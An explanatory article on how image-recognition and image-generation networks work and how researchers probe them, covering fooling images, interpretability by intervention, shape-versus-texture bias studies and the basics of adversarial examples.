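# How machine vision differs from human vision, and why images made by machines are hard to explain

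## What image models compute, and what it means to explain an image

Machine vision is the branch of computing that deals with interpreting and producing images. Since 2012 most of it has relied on deep neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from numbers fitted to example data instead of rules a programmer wrote. Some of these networks assign photographs labels such as "fountain", and others generate pictures from sentences. They work well enough for everyday use, but they often respond to patterns that people overlook or cannot see. This makes it hard to find out what a network relied on when it labeled a picture, or why it generated the picture it did.

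In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a black square and changed it over 50,000 trials. Each trial gave one color channel of one random pixel a random value, and the program kept the change only if it raised a network's confidence in a chosen label. The final square was still nearly black, with colored specks on about 3.6% of its pixels. ViT-B/16, a widely used network, gave such pictures the chosen label with a median confidence of 99.6% across 1,000 labels, including "fountain," "safety pin" and "chainlink fence." Two older networks, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, reached medians of 98.0% and 96.9% with even fewer specks, although their confidence stayed low for some labels and the mean was below 80%. The study tested no human viewers, but people would probably not see a safety pin in these pictures.

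The effect is more than ten years old. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred "fooling images" with an evolutionary algorithm, and AlexNet labeled many of them with over 99% confidence. They added a caveat: once a viewer knows the label, part of the answer often becomes visible. Their "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and their "baseball" has red stitching on white. The search needed only whatever sets a class apart from the other classes, so it produced that and left out the rest of the object. The specks on the black square offer no such consolation. Gupta and colleagues also tried the obvious repair, which is to show each network thousands of fooling images under a new label of their own. With three times as many trials, the same search then reached 99.99% on ViT-B/16. (It was a light repair, since they retrained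 only the last layer.)

An image model's high confidence does not guarantee that a picture contains anything a person would recognize, at least when someone has searched for an exception. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) started with photographs that a network had labeled correctly and distorted them heavily without changing the network's label. Small photographs became color noise, yet the confidence stayed near 100%, and warning systems that look for low confidence flagged none of them. The evidence about what people recognize in these pictures is thin. It comes from a pilot with five participants and a test on a second network, which still recognized 48.5% of the most distorted pictures. The same networks are mostly right about ordinary photographs, but it remains unclear what in those photographs leads them to the right label.

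### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories. It receives a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The first layer consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. (The word also covers the whole list of such numbers that a layer produces for a given image.) The activations of one layer feed the next, and the last layer produces one score per category. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into confidences:

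$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of category $c$, and the sum runs over all categories, so the confidences always add up to one. This partly explains the fooling result. If one score out of 1,000 exceeds every other by 12, its category gets 99.4% confidence, even if the picture doesn't resemble anything. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option unless someone adds that category.

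The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them automatically. A program runs a batch of labeled photographs through the network, checks how much confidence the correct label received, and calculates which small change to each weight would have raised that confidence. It makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. AlexNet, the network that made this approach dominant, learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that AlexNet cut the error rate in the 2012 ImageNet competition to 16.4%, from 25.8% the year before.

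Training favors any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people use it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Comparative Vision Science* says a root cause of the gap between machine and human vision is that networks pick up predictive patterns that people largely ignore. These patterns are also relevant to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for most people to notice but enough to change a network's answer.

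The two main designs differ in how information travels across the picture. A convolutional network (CNN), such as AlexNet or ResNet-50, slides small learned filters over the image, applying the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a map of activations that are high wherever its pattern occurs. Early filters cover a few pixels, and later layers cover larger areas by combining neighboring outputs. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches (196 in ViT-B/16) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called self-attention mixes some information from all the other patches into each one, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain. Many ViTs also have an extra summary token that gathers information from the whole picture. According to *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026), this token contributes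 more closely to the final prediction.

Because of this mixing, a strong activation at one patch of a ViT may depend little on that patch. A feature is a property of images that a network has learned to respond to. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes one that responds to an open mouth only when the image also shows eyes and a nose, though an observer might take it for an open-mouth detector.

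### Matching pictures with text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that encodes images and another that encodes text. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million image-text pairs from the web so that a picture and its own caption received similar lists of numbers, while mismatched pairs received dissimilar ones. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a many-dimensional space. CLIP has no fixed list of categories, so to classify a photograph, a user writes candidate captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the one most similar to the photograph. Developers can also attach a classification layer to the image encoder and train both on labeled photographs, as *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) does. A later model, SigLIP, uses a different training formula for the same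 purpose.

*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) presents almost empty pictures that CLIP ranks as the best match for a chosen target out of 1,000. In a test on 64 ImageNet targets, 93.8% of the pictures succeeded in their original form, 14.1% after ordinary JPEG compression, and 4.7% after a crop to the central 90%. These matches depend on exact pixel values, so anyone judging a claim about such a picture should first re-save it and test it again.

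### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, describe the usual design and study one example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In training, an encoder first compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent image, from which a matching decoder can restore the picture. A program then mixes noise into the latent image:

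$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions at noise level $t$. The denoising network receives the mixture, the noise level and a text description, and it learns to predict the noise. Generation runs this backwards:

1. The program fills a latent image with pure random noise.
2. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the denoising network receives at every step along with the latent image. Current networks are mostly transformers and treat the latent image as a sequence of patches.
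3. The network predicts the noise and the program removes a portion of it. Yamamoto and colleagues used 28 such steps.
4. The decoder turns the finished latent image into pixels.

Partway through, the program can also remove all the predicted noise at once and decode the result as a preview. Early previews are blurred, but Yamamoto and colleagues could read much of the final layout, lighting and viewpoint from the network's activations at step 6. Textures and colors became readable later.

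The prompt determines only part of the image. In one example, the prompt "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter, although it didn't mention a color. The green came from the starting noise and from what the model's weights had retained from the training images. The same prompt with different noise produces a different picture. The question "Why is the letter green?" can therefore be about the prompt, the noise or the training data, and each requires a different investigation.

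### Pictures as evidence and pictures as products

The black square with specks and the green letter are both machine-made images, but people make them for different reasons. Gupta and colleagues made theirs to find out what a classifier responds to. The usual method for making such pictures is to pick a score or an activation inside a network and adjust the pixels until it rises. The resulting picture is evidence about the network, but an investigator still has to establish whether the network uses the same pattern on ordinary photographs. The investigator also has to establish how much of the picture comes from the method, since adjustments that make it legible to people can make it less like what the network responds to.

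With an image generator, the picture is what needs explaining. It may look natural, but that doesn't show how it came about. A tree in a generated landscape can look equally convincing whether the prompt included one or the model adds trees to most landscapes.

### Too complex to follow, or clear and still strange

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two obstacles to explanation that people often confuse. One is inscrutability, which occurs when a model's rules are too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow. Their minimum standard for understanding a model is that a person could work out in their head what it will return for a given input. No image network comes close to meeting this standard. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that the individual units are simple and well understood, but a decision results from hundreds of thousands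 of them and millions of connections.

A rule can also be short and fully known but still make no sense to people. Selbst and Barocas call such a rule nonintuitive, and they quote an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm in which marketers choose which style of shoe to advertise to a person based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast. They avoid the word "counterintuitive" because people have no expectation about fruit and shoes for the rule to contradict.

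Selbst and Barocas were mainly concerned with credit and similar decisions, where experts usually pick the variables. Image networks form their own variables, and Selbst and Barocas remark that some of these may have no equivalent in human cognition. Suppose an investigator shows that a classifier tells two lizard species apart by a faint grain in the background of the photographs. The rule can be stated in one sentence, so the classifier is no longer inscrutable on this point. But nobody yet knows why the grain goes with the species, or whether it will in next year's photographs. To find out, the investigator has to look beyond the network, at who took the pictures and with what camera. Selbst and Barocas likewise conclude that explaining why any model has the rules it does requires looking at the process that produced it.

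### What an investigator can ask

"Why did the model give this answer?" covers several narrower questions. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort existing methods by whether they attribute an output to parts of the input, components inside the network, or training examples. They find the same few techniques in all three fields, the simplest being to change something and record what happens to the output. The table adds a question about visual cues, which concerns a model's general behavior more than any one image.

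| Question | Test | Result that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which cue does the model follow? | Show pictures in which shape and texture point to different objects, or remove one cue | The label goes with one cue, or accuracy falls without it |
| Which pixels mattered in this picture? | Cover or blur one region at a time | Confidence drops more for some regions than for others |
| Which internal feature mattered? | Set its activation to zero and let the rest of the network run | The output changes more than it does for a randomly chosen feature |
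| Which training images mattered? | Train the model again without them | The new model gives a different output |

Retraining a model takes so much computation that researchers usually estimate the result instead. Answering one question about a model also doesn't answer the others. For example, a heat map may show that an aircraft's wing mattered without showing whether the classifier used the wing's shape or its paint.

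### Why changing something beats watching

Every test in the table involves an intervention, a deliberate change to the input, the activations or the training data. Many claims about image models rest instead on observation, which takes less work. For example, someone collects the pictures that activate a unit most strongly, finds trees in all of them and calls it a tree detector. That description may be accurate and still reveal nothing about what the network does with the unit, because trees in photographs appear with snow, mountains and sky, and the network's label may depend on those. Gu and colleagues found two features that activated on nearly identical images and regions, although one related to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. An intervention separates the effect of a unit or feature from the effects of whatever occurs with it. If an investigator sets the tree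 unit to zero and changes nothing else, the snow and sky are still in the picture, so any change in the output must have come through that unit.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a CNN that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They first matched units to visual concepts by comparing the area where a unit was active with the area that a separate program had marked as, say, trees. Then they switched units off. The four units whose removal did the most damage to the label "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units, it fell to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%, but accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed. They also tested a generator of church scenes,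 which was a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design than diffusion. Switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the generator filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. *GAN Dissection* (2018) had already compared two ways of choosing such units, by their overlap with trees and by their measured effect on trees.

A feature can also correlate strongly with a class but have little effect on the model's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied a classifier of aircraft types using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The 50 image patches that activated one feature most strongly all came from Boeing 737s, and most showed the rear landing gear. Setting that feature to zero across the whole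 image lowered the score for the correct label by 0.07 on average but changed no labels. Nor did zeroing any of the seven other features tested. Blurring the region around the patches where the eight features were strongest did change the label in 22% of cases, against 4.5% for regions chosen at random. The features therefore marked regions that affected the label, though no label depended on any one feature. Sharma's likely explanation is that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features, so removing one leaves enough of the rest. The test covered only eight hand-picked features in one small model, and switching off a whole group at once might have given a different result.

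*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is about language models, but its reasoning also applies to image models. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it distinguishes three kinds of claim: association (A goes with B), intervention (changing A changes B, on the inputs tested) and counterfactual (for this particular input, changing A would have changed B). Each needs stronger evidence than the one before it. A claim about what decided the model's output for one picture is counterfactual, so an average over many pictures does not establish it. Across many photographs, the network depends on Bau and colleagues' 20 units to apply the label "ski resort", but an investigator can learn whether it depended on them for one disputed photograph only by running that photograph again with the units off. Even then, the answer holds for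 that particular change, and a network may respond to having units forced to zero, or to a blurred square in a photograph, in ways it would not respond to any ordinary picture.

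## Testing whether a model relies on shape, texture or colour

Ordinary photographs nearly always show an object's shape and texture together, so researchers have to separate them to learn which one a model uses. They can test the model on images in which the two conflict, which measures cue preference, or which cue decides the label. They can also weaken one cue to measure feature reliance, or how much the model's accuracy depends on that cue. These methods have produced conflicting results for CNNs, and in 2026 a new way of weakening the cues reversed the result again.

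### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced the best-known test of cue preference, the cue-conflict test. Some findings had conflicted with the common assumption that CNNs assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. For example, a CNN restricted to windows of 33 by 33 pixels still had the right ImageNet label among its top five answers 86.4% of the time. Simple tests with silhouettes and line drawings could not show whether CNNs relied on texture. CNNs did badly on these pictures, but they had not been trained on such pictures, so either the missing texture or the unfamiliar format might explain the failure.

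The cue-conflict test uses pictures that look roughly like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 everyday categories. The texture pictures showed skin or fur for animals, and many bottles together for bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks labeled correctly, then combined objects and textures by style transfer. This technique uses a CNN's activations at particular positions to describe a picture's layout, and statistics of which units are active together, regardless of position, to describe its style. A program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout matches, say, a cat and its style matches elephant skin. ResNet-50 labeled the resulting gray, wrinkled cat "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

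Ten people and four networks labeled 1,280 such hybrids. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels counted toward the same 16 categories. The score, called shape bias, is

$$B = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

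Ten other people, told to ignore texture, gave almost the same answers as those with neutral instructions. Another ten, told to ignore shape, still chose the shape much of the time. Geirhos and colleagues also tried filling plain silhouettes with a texture instead of using style transfer. People again favored shape, but the CNNs favored texture less strongly, an early sign that the result depends partly on how the pictures are made.

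The preference also depends on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 with the same design, trained on these pictures, had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, against 76.1% with the usual training. Training on both sets and then again on the original photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%, which suggested that learning shape also helps a network on ordinary pictures.

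### What the ratio leaves out

The cue-conflict test became standard, and researchers have since applied it to many kinds of model, even to image generators used as classifiers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out a weakness in its score. Suppose that network A gives the shape label to 8% of the hybrids and the texture label to 2%, while network B gives them to 80% and 20%. For 1,000 pictures, their shape biases are

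$$\frac{80}{80+20} = \frac{800}{800+200} = 0.8$$

The scores are identical, yet network A recognized neither cue in 900 of the 1,000 pictures. For the same reason, a rising shape bias can mean that a network has become better at recognizing shapes or worse at recognizing textures.

Real CNNs are closer to network A than the published ratios suggest. Kim and colleagues tested a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs with all 1,000 labels available. On average, 4% of the answers matched the shape and 21% the texture, so about three quarters matched neither. When only a short list of preselected categories counted, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. A network whose top three answers are "rabbit," "cat" and "dog" gets credit for "cat" if "rabbit" is not on the list. For ResNet-50, however, the ratio hardly changed, from 0.22 with the short list to 0.19 with all labels. The short list makes the network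 look much better at recognizing the pictures, but it does not create the preference for texture.

People also have trouble with these pictures, especially the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original hybrids. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for complete agreement, 0 for no more than chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. This makes the human score of 95.9% harder to interpret. People may have struggled with the "ignore shape" instruction because many of the textures were hard to name, rather than because shape is hard to ignore, as Geirhos and colleagues inferred.

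Kim and colleagues also retested the network that had reached 76.7% accuracy after training on repainted and original photographs. Its shape bias was 0.23, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-50's. The last round of training had apparently removed the network's preference for shape, so shape bias is a poor explanation for the gain in accuracy.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues had run the test:

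- Style transfer carries over more than texture. The "texture" of a chair or a clock brings its colors and pieces of its outline with it.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object. A CNN gathers evidence from every position, so it receives far more of the texture than of the shape.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape.

They also objected more generally that a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues even if it could do without that cue on ordinary photographs. So they measured how much networks rely on each cue without putting cues in conflict. They altered 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, in four ways. They cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. They did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt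 local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar color, so that fine detail fades while strong edges survive. They removed color by converting the photograph to grayscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from a grid of words instead of icons and could also click "not clear." The table gives accuracy on altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

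| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT version) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. People kept 76% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no built-in bias toward texture and rely mainly on local shape. Training again made a large difference, as the same design kept 62% after a longer schedule with more heavily altered training pictures. CLIP, which learned from captions, came closest to people in every column.

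Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, with exceptions including zebras, spider's webs and guacamole. But ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Results from ImageNet models may therefore not apply to a skin-lesion classifier.

The 28% figure reflects more than the loss of shape, because shuffling a photograph also draws a grid of false edges across it. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues pasted the seams of a shuffled photograph onto the intact original. With an 8-by-8 grid, the seams alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its normal accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The loss of shape clearly did further damage, but the seams caused much of the drop. (ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 91% with the seams and 35% with full shuffling,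 so its loss comes mostly from the rearrangement.) The scoring rule also lowered the score, because an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the category more than 50% confidence. When the top answer counted regardless of confidence, the 28% became 36%.

The disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is also partly about terminology. The cue-conflict test counts a crowd of bottles as a texture, but Burgert and colleagues would call each bottle's outline local shape. A network that responds to small outlines would therefore show a preference for "texture" in the hybrids and a reliance on "local shape" in the shuffled photographs.

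### Comparing equal amounts of damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that accuracy may drop either because the network relies heavily on the altered cue or because the alteration destroyed much of the information that distinguishes one category from another. Burgert and colleagues had checked that each alteration affected the intended cue, but their own measurements suggest that the alterations were not equally strong. Shuffling left 18% of the measured edge structure in place, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the measured fine detail. These percentages are also not directly comparable, because the edge measurements can drop sharply while the object remains perfectly recognizable, as happened when Jiang and colleagues shifted a photograph sideways by five pixels.

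Their remedy is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder an alteration makes it to separate the categories. The calculation does not involve the networks under test:

1. A program describes each photograph by a fixed set of measurements, which record how strongly the colors vary at different scales in 21 regions of the picture.
2. From the unaltered photographs alone, it finds the combinations of these measurements (at most 15) that best separate the 16 categories. Each photograph becomes a point $\mathbf{z}_i$ in the resulting space.
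3. It computes how far the category averages $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ lie from the overall average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and how far the photographs lie from the average of their own category. Here $n_k$ is the number of photographs in category $k$:

$$S_B = \sum_k n_k \lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_k - \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k \rVert^2$$

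4. It repeats the third step for the altered photographs, in the same space, and compares the two ratios ($\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero):

$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If $J$ is 2.0 for the clean photographs and 1.5 after blurring, the SDI is 0.25. By this estimate, a blur and a distortion that both score 0.25 damage the images equally, so a network that loses more accuracy to the blur than to the distortion relies more on what the blur removed.

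Jiang and colleagues used 800 photographs chosen in the same way as before but altered them differently. They weakened texture with an ordinary Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the picture smoothly along a grid, which leaves no seams. They tried many strengths of each and compared the two wherever their SDI values overlapped. All five CNNs lost more accuracy to the blur than to the warping, which suggested that texture was the more important cue.

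It is tempting to credit the matching for this reversal, as Jiang and colleagues do, but their other results suggest that the new alterations did much of the work. They also tested one representative strength of each alteration, before any matching:

| | Burgert and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues, before matching |
|---|---|---|
| Way of disrupting shape | Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid | Smooth warping |
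| Way of weakening texture | Bilateral filter | Gaussian blur |
| Accuracy ResNet-50 kept with disrupted shape | 28% | 72% |
| Accuracy ResNet-50 kept with weakened texture | 80% | 64% |

Four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blur than to warping at these settings. EfficientNet was the exception, keeping 75% under blur and 73% under warping. Matching reversed the order for EfficientNet and left it unchanged for the other four. The studies may have used differently trained ResNet-50s, which could account for some of the difference between the columns, but the largest change is in the row for shape. By the usual edge measurements, warping disrupted shape about as severely as shuffling did, yet the network kept far more of its accuracy under warping, which leaves an object's parts connected, such as a dog's ears and head.

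The blur softens outlines as well as textures such as fur, so it does not test texture alone. It reduced one of the two edge measurements to 57% of its original value. Some of the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore depend on fine contours. The bilateral filter preserves edges better but removes less texture.

The SDI's space comes from the same 800 photographs that it scores, with up to 512 numbers per photograph, so some of the separation it measures in the unaltered photographs may be a chance fit that almost any alteration would spoil. Three other ways of calculating separation gave broadly similar trends, but a different set of measurements could match a given blur with a milder or stronger warp. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the alterations, models, photographs and measurements they chose. They did not test how well people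 label the blurred and warped pictures, so it is unclear whether the CNNs' greater loss under blur distinguishes them from people.

Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than either one draws. ResNet-50 performs poorly on images with shuffled pieces or false edges, and it performs better under smooth warping than under blur. Vision transformers are generally more robust. At the representative settings, the five that Jiang and colleagues tested kept 84% of their accuracy on average under both blur and warping, while the CNNs kept 68% under blur and 72% under warping.

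### Showing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues also measured preference, but their test, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue in a separate picture instead of combining them in a hybrid. For shape, a program cuts out the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, it takes patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. The 6,000 source photographs cover ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs.

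People find these pictures much easier to recognize than the hybrids. In one study, 66 participants named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly. Fleiss' kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, up from 0.73 and 0.29. ImageNet-trained CNNs, with all 1,000 labels available, correctly labelled 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

The score also uses all the labels. If the correct label is in position $r_i$ when the network's answers to picture $i$ are in order of confidence, the picture earns $1/r_i$ points, and the sensitivity to a cue is the average over its $N$ pictures:

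$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label ranked second scores half a point, and one ranked hundredth scores a hundredth of a point. Shape and texture are scored separately, so a network can do well or badly on both.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it had no clear preference. Results from other training methods show that the old ratio can be misleading. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from slightly altered images until small changes no longer mislead it, raised the shape bias on the hybrids from 0.22 to 0.74 in one of its strongest forms. But on the new pictures, the same network's shape score fell to 0.43 and its texture score to 0.50, so it had not become better at recognizing shapes. Another method, which blends and masks the training pictures, raised the shape score to 0.85 and the texture score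 to 0.68, although the shape bias on the hybrids fell to 0.20.

REFINED-BIAS measures something slightly different from the original test. Its pictures contain no conflict between cues, so it measures how well a network recognizes each cue alone. A network might recognize both well and still follow texture when they disagree. The shape and texture scores also come from different objects, so the balance between them depends on which categories the researchers chose. To validate the test, Kim and colleagues checked whether training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape raised the preference for shape. The methods did, but the effect disappeared when the check was repeated with less distinctive categories. The texture score would be of little use for a classifier of cars or boats, whose metal surfaces look much alike.

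### Training on what a child sees

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tried to train networks to prefer shape, as humans do. Newborns' vision is blurred, pale and low in contrast, and it sharpens over years. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and turned them into a training schedule, which they call a developmental visual diet. Early in training, the network receives heavily blurred photographs with little colour. The procedure also splits each photograph into coarse and fine waves of light and dark and deletes the weak ones. All three restrictions ease as the simulated age rises. The tests use normal, sharp pictures.

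They trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, and gave them the original cue-conflict test.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sharp photographs | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Visual diet, tuned for accuracy | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Visual diet, balanced | 0.83 | 58.7% |

A version tuned for shape bias reached 0.90, about the level of four-year-old children. Surprisingly, the contrast restriction mattered more than blur. Alone, it raised the shape bias to 0.73, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41. Lu and colleagues explain that strong, coarse waves carry most of an object's outline, while weak ones carry mostly texture, and blur does not separate the two. The order of the restrictions also helped, since networks that received them in random order ended up with a lower shape bias.

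These scores come from the same ratio and the same hybrids that Kim and colleagues criticize, so much of the evidence rests on a second test, IllusionBench. It contains 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape, such as a forest arranged to look like a cat. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them, and the network trained on the shape-tuned version of the visual diet did so in 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with transferred styles named only 14.3%, although such networks do well on the cue-conflict test. A high shape bias on the hybrids therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can combine separate elements into a whole shape.

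Lu and colleagues also tested three vision-language models, which accept pictures and reply in text. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15.2% of the pictures, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Meta's Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these figures don't show how current models perform. They are also hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues say they explicitly prompted the models to find the shape, but in the prompt they print, they only ask for the most likely of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Because they don't mention a hidden shape, a model could follow the prompt by naming something in the forest.

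### Choosing a test

These studies suggest the following procedure for determining which cue a particular model uses, or for checking someone else's claim about it.

1. **Decide between preference and reliance.** If the worry is that an aircraft classifier will mislabel a plane in another airline's paint, the cues will conflict in use, and a conflict test fits. If the worry is that it will fail in fog or at low resolution, one cue will be weak, and a suppression test fits. A claim about one does not support a claim about the other. Patterns that people cannot see fall outside both tests, because nobody can build a picture around a cue they don't know about.

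2. **Use pictures from the model's own field.** Medical and aerial images gave different results from everyday photographs, and style transfer works poorly for categories without a distinctive surface.

3. **Test people on the same pictures.** Give them the same exposure time in every condition, words instead of icons, and a "not clear" option. For hybrids, ask them to name both cues. If they cannot name the texture, their preference for shape means little. If they fail on a blurred picture as often as the model does, the failure doesn't show a difference between machine and human vision.

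4. **Match the damage, and vary the tool.** Run each alteration at several strengths and compare cues at a similar SDI or a similar loss of human accuracy. Use at least two alterations per cue, such as shuffling and warping for shape. If the ranking of the cues changes with the tool, as it did for ResNet-50, report the result for each tool and make no general claim about shape or texture. Test side effects separately, as Burgert and colleagues did with the seams, and find out whether the model trained on similar alterations. A network that has practiced on blurred pictures will seem to rely less on texture in a blur test.

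5. **Score over the full label set.** Report how many answers matched the shape, how many matched the texture and how many matched neither, along with any ratio. When a published claim gives only a shape bias, ask for these three numbers first. If most answers matched neither cue, the ratio describes a small and perhaps unusual share of the pictures.

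## Detecting patterns that models use and people overlook

Researchers look for patterns that nobody has noticed by starting with the network instead of a known cue. They make an adversarial example by altering a photograph enough to change the label the network gives it, but too slightly for most people to notice. Then they check whether the alteration is related to the new label in ordinary photographs.

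### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose that a classifier's score for a label is simply a weighted sum of its $n$ input values:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

An attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. All the changes then push in the same direction. If $m$ is the mean absolute weight, the total shift is

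$$\Delta s = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01, moving every value by one step gives

$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

If two labels were tied, this shift would give one of them 99.7% of their combined confidence. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, random steps of 1/255 up or down typically shift the score by about 0.015.

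Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range left the digits readable but raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, they calculated how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error, then moved every pixel one step in the direction that would increase it. One deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. A later and stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the limit on how much each pixel can change.

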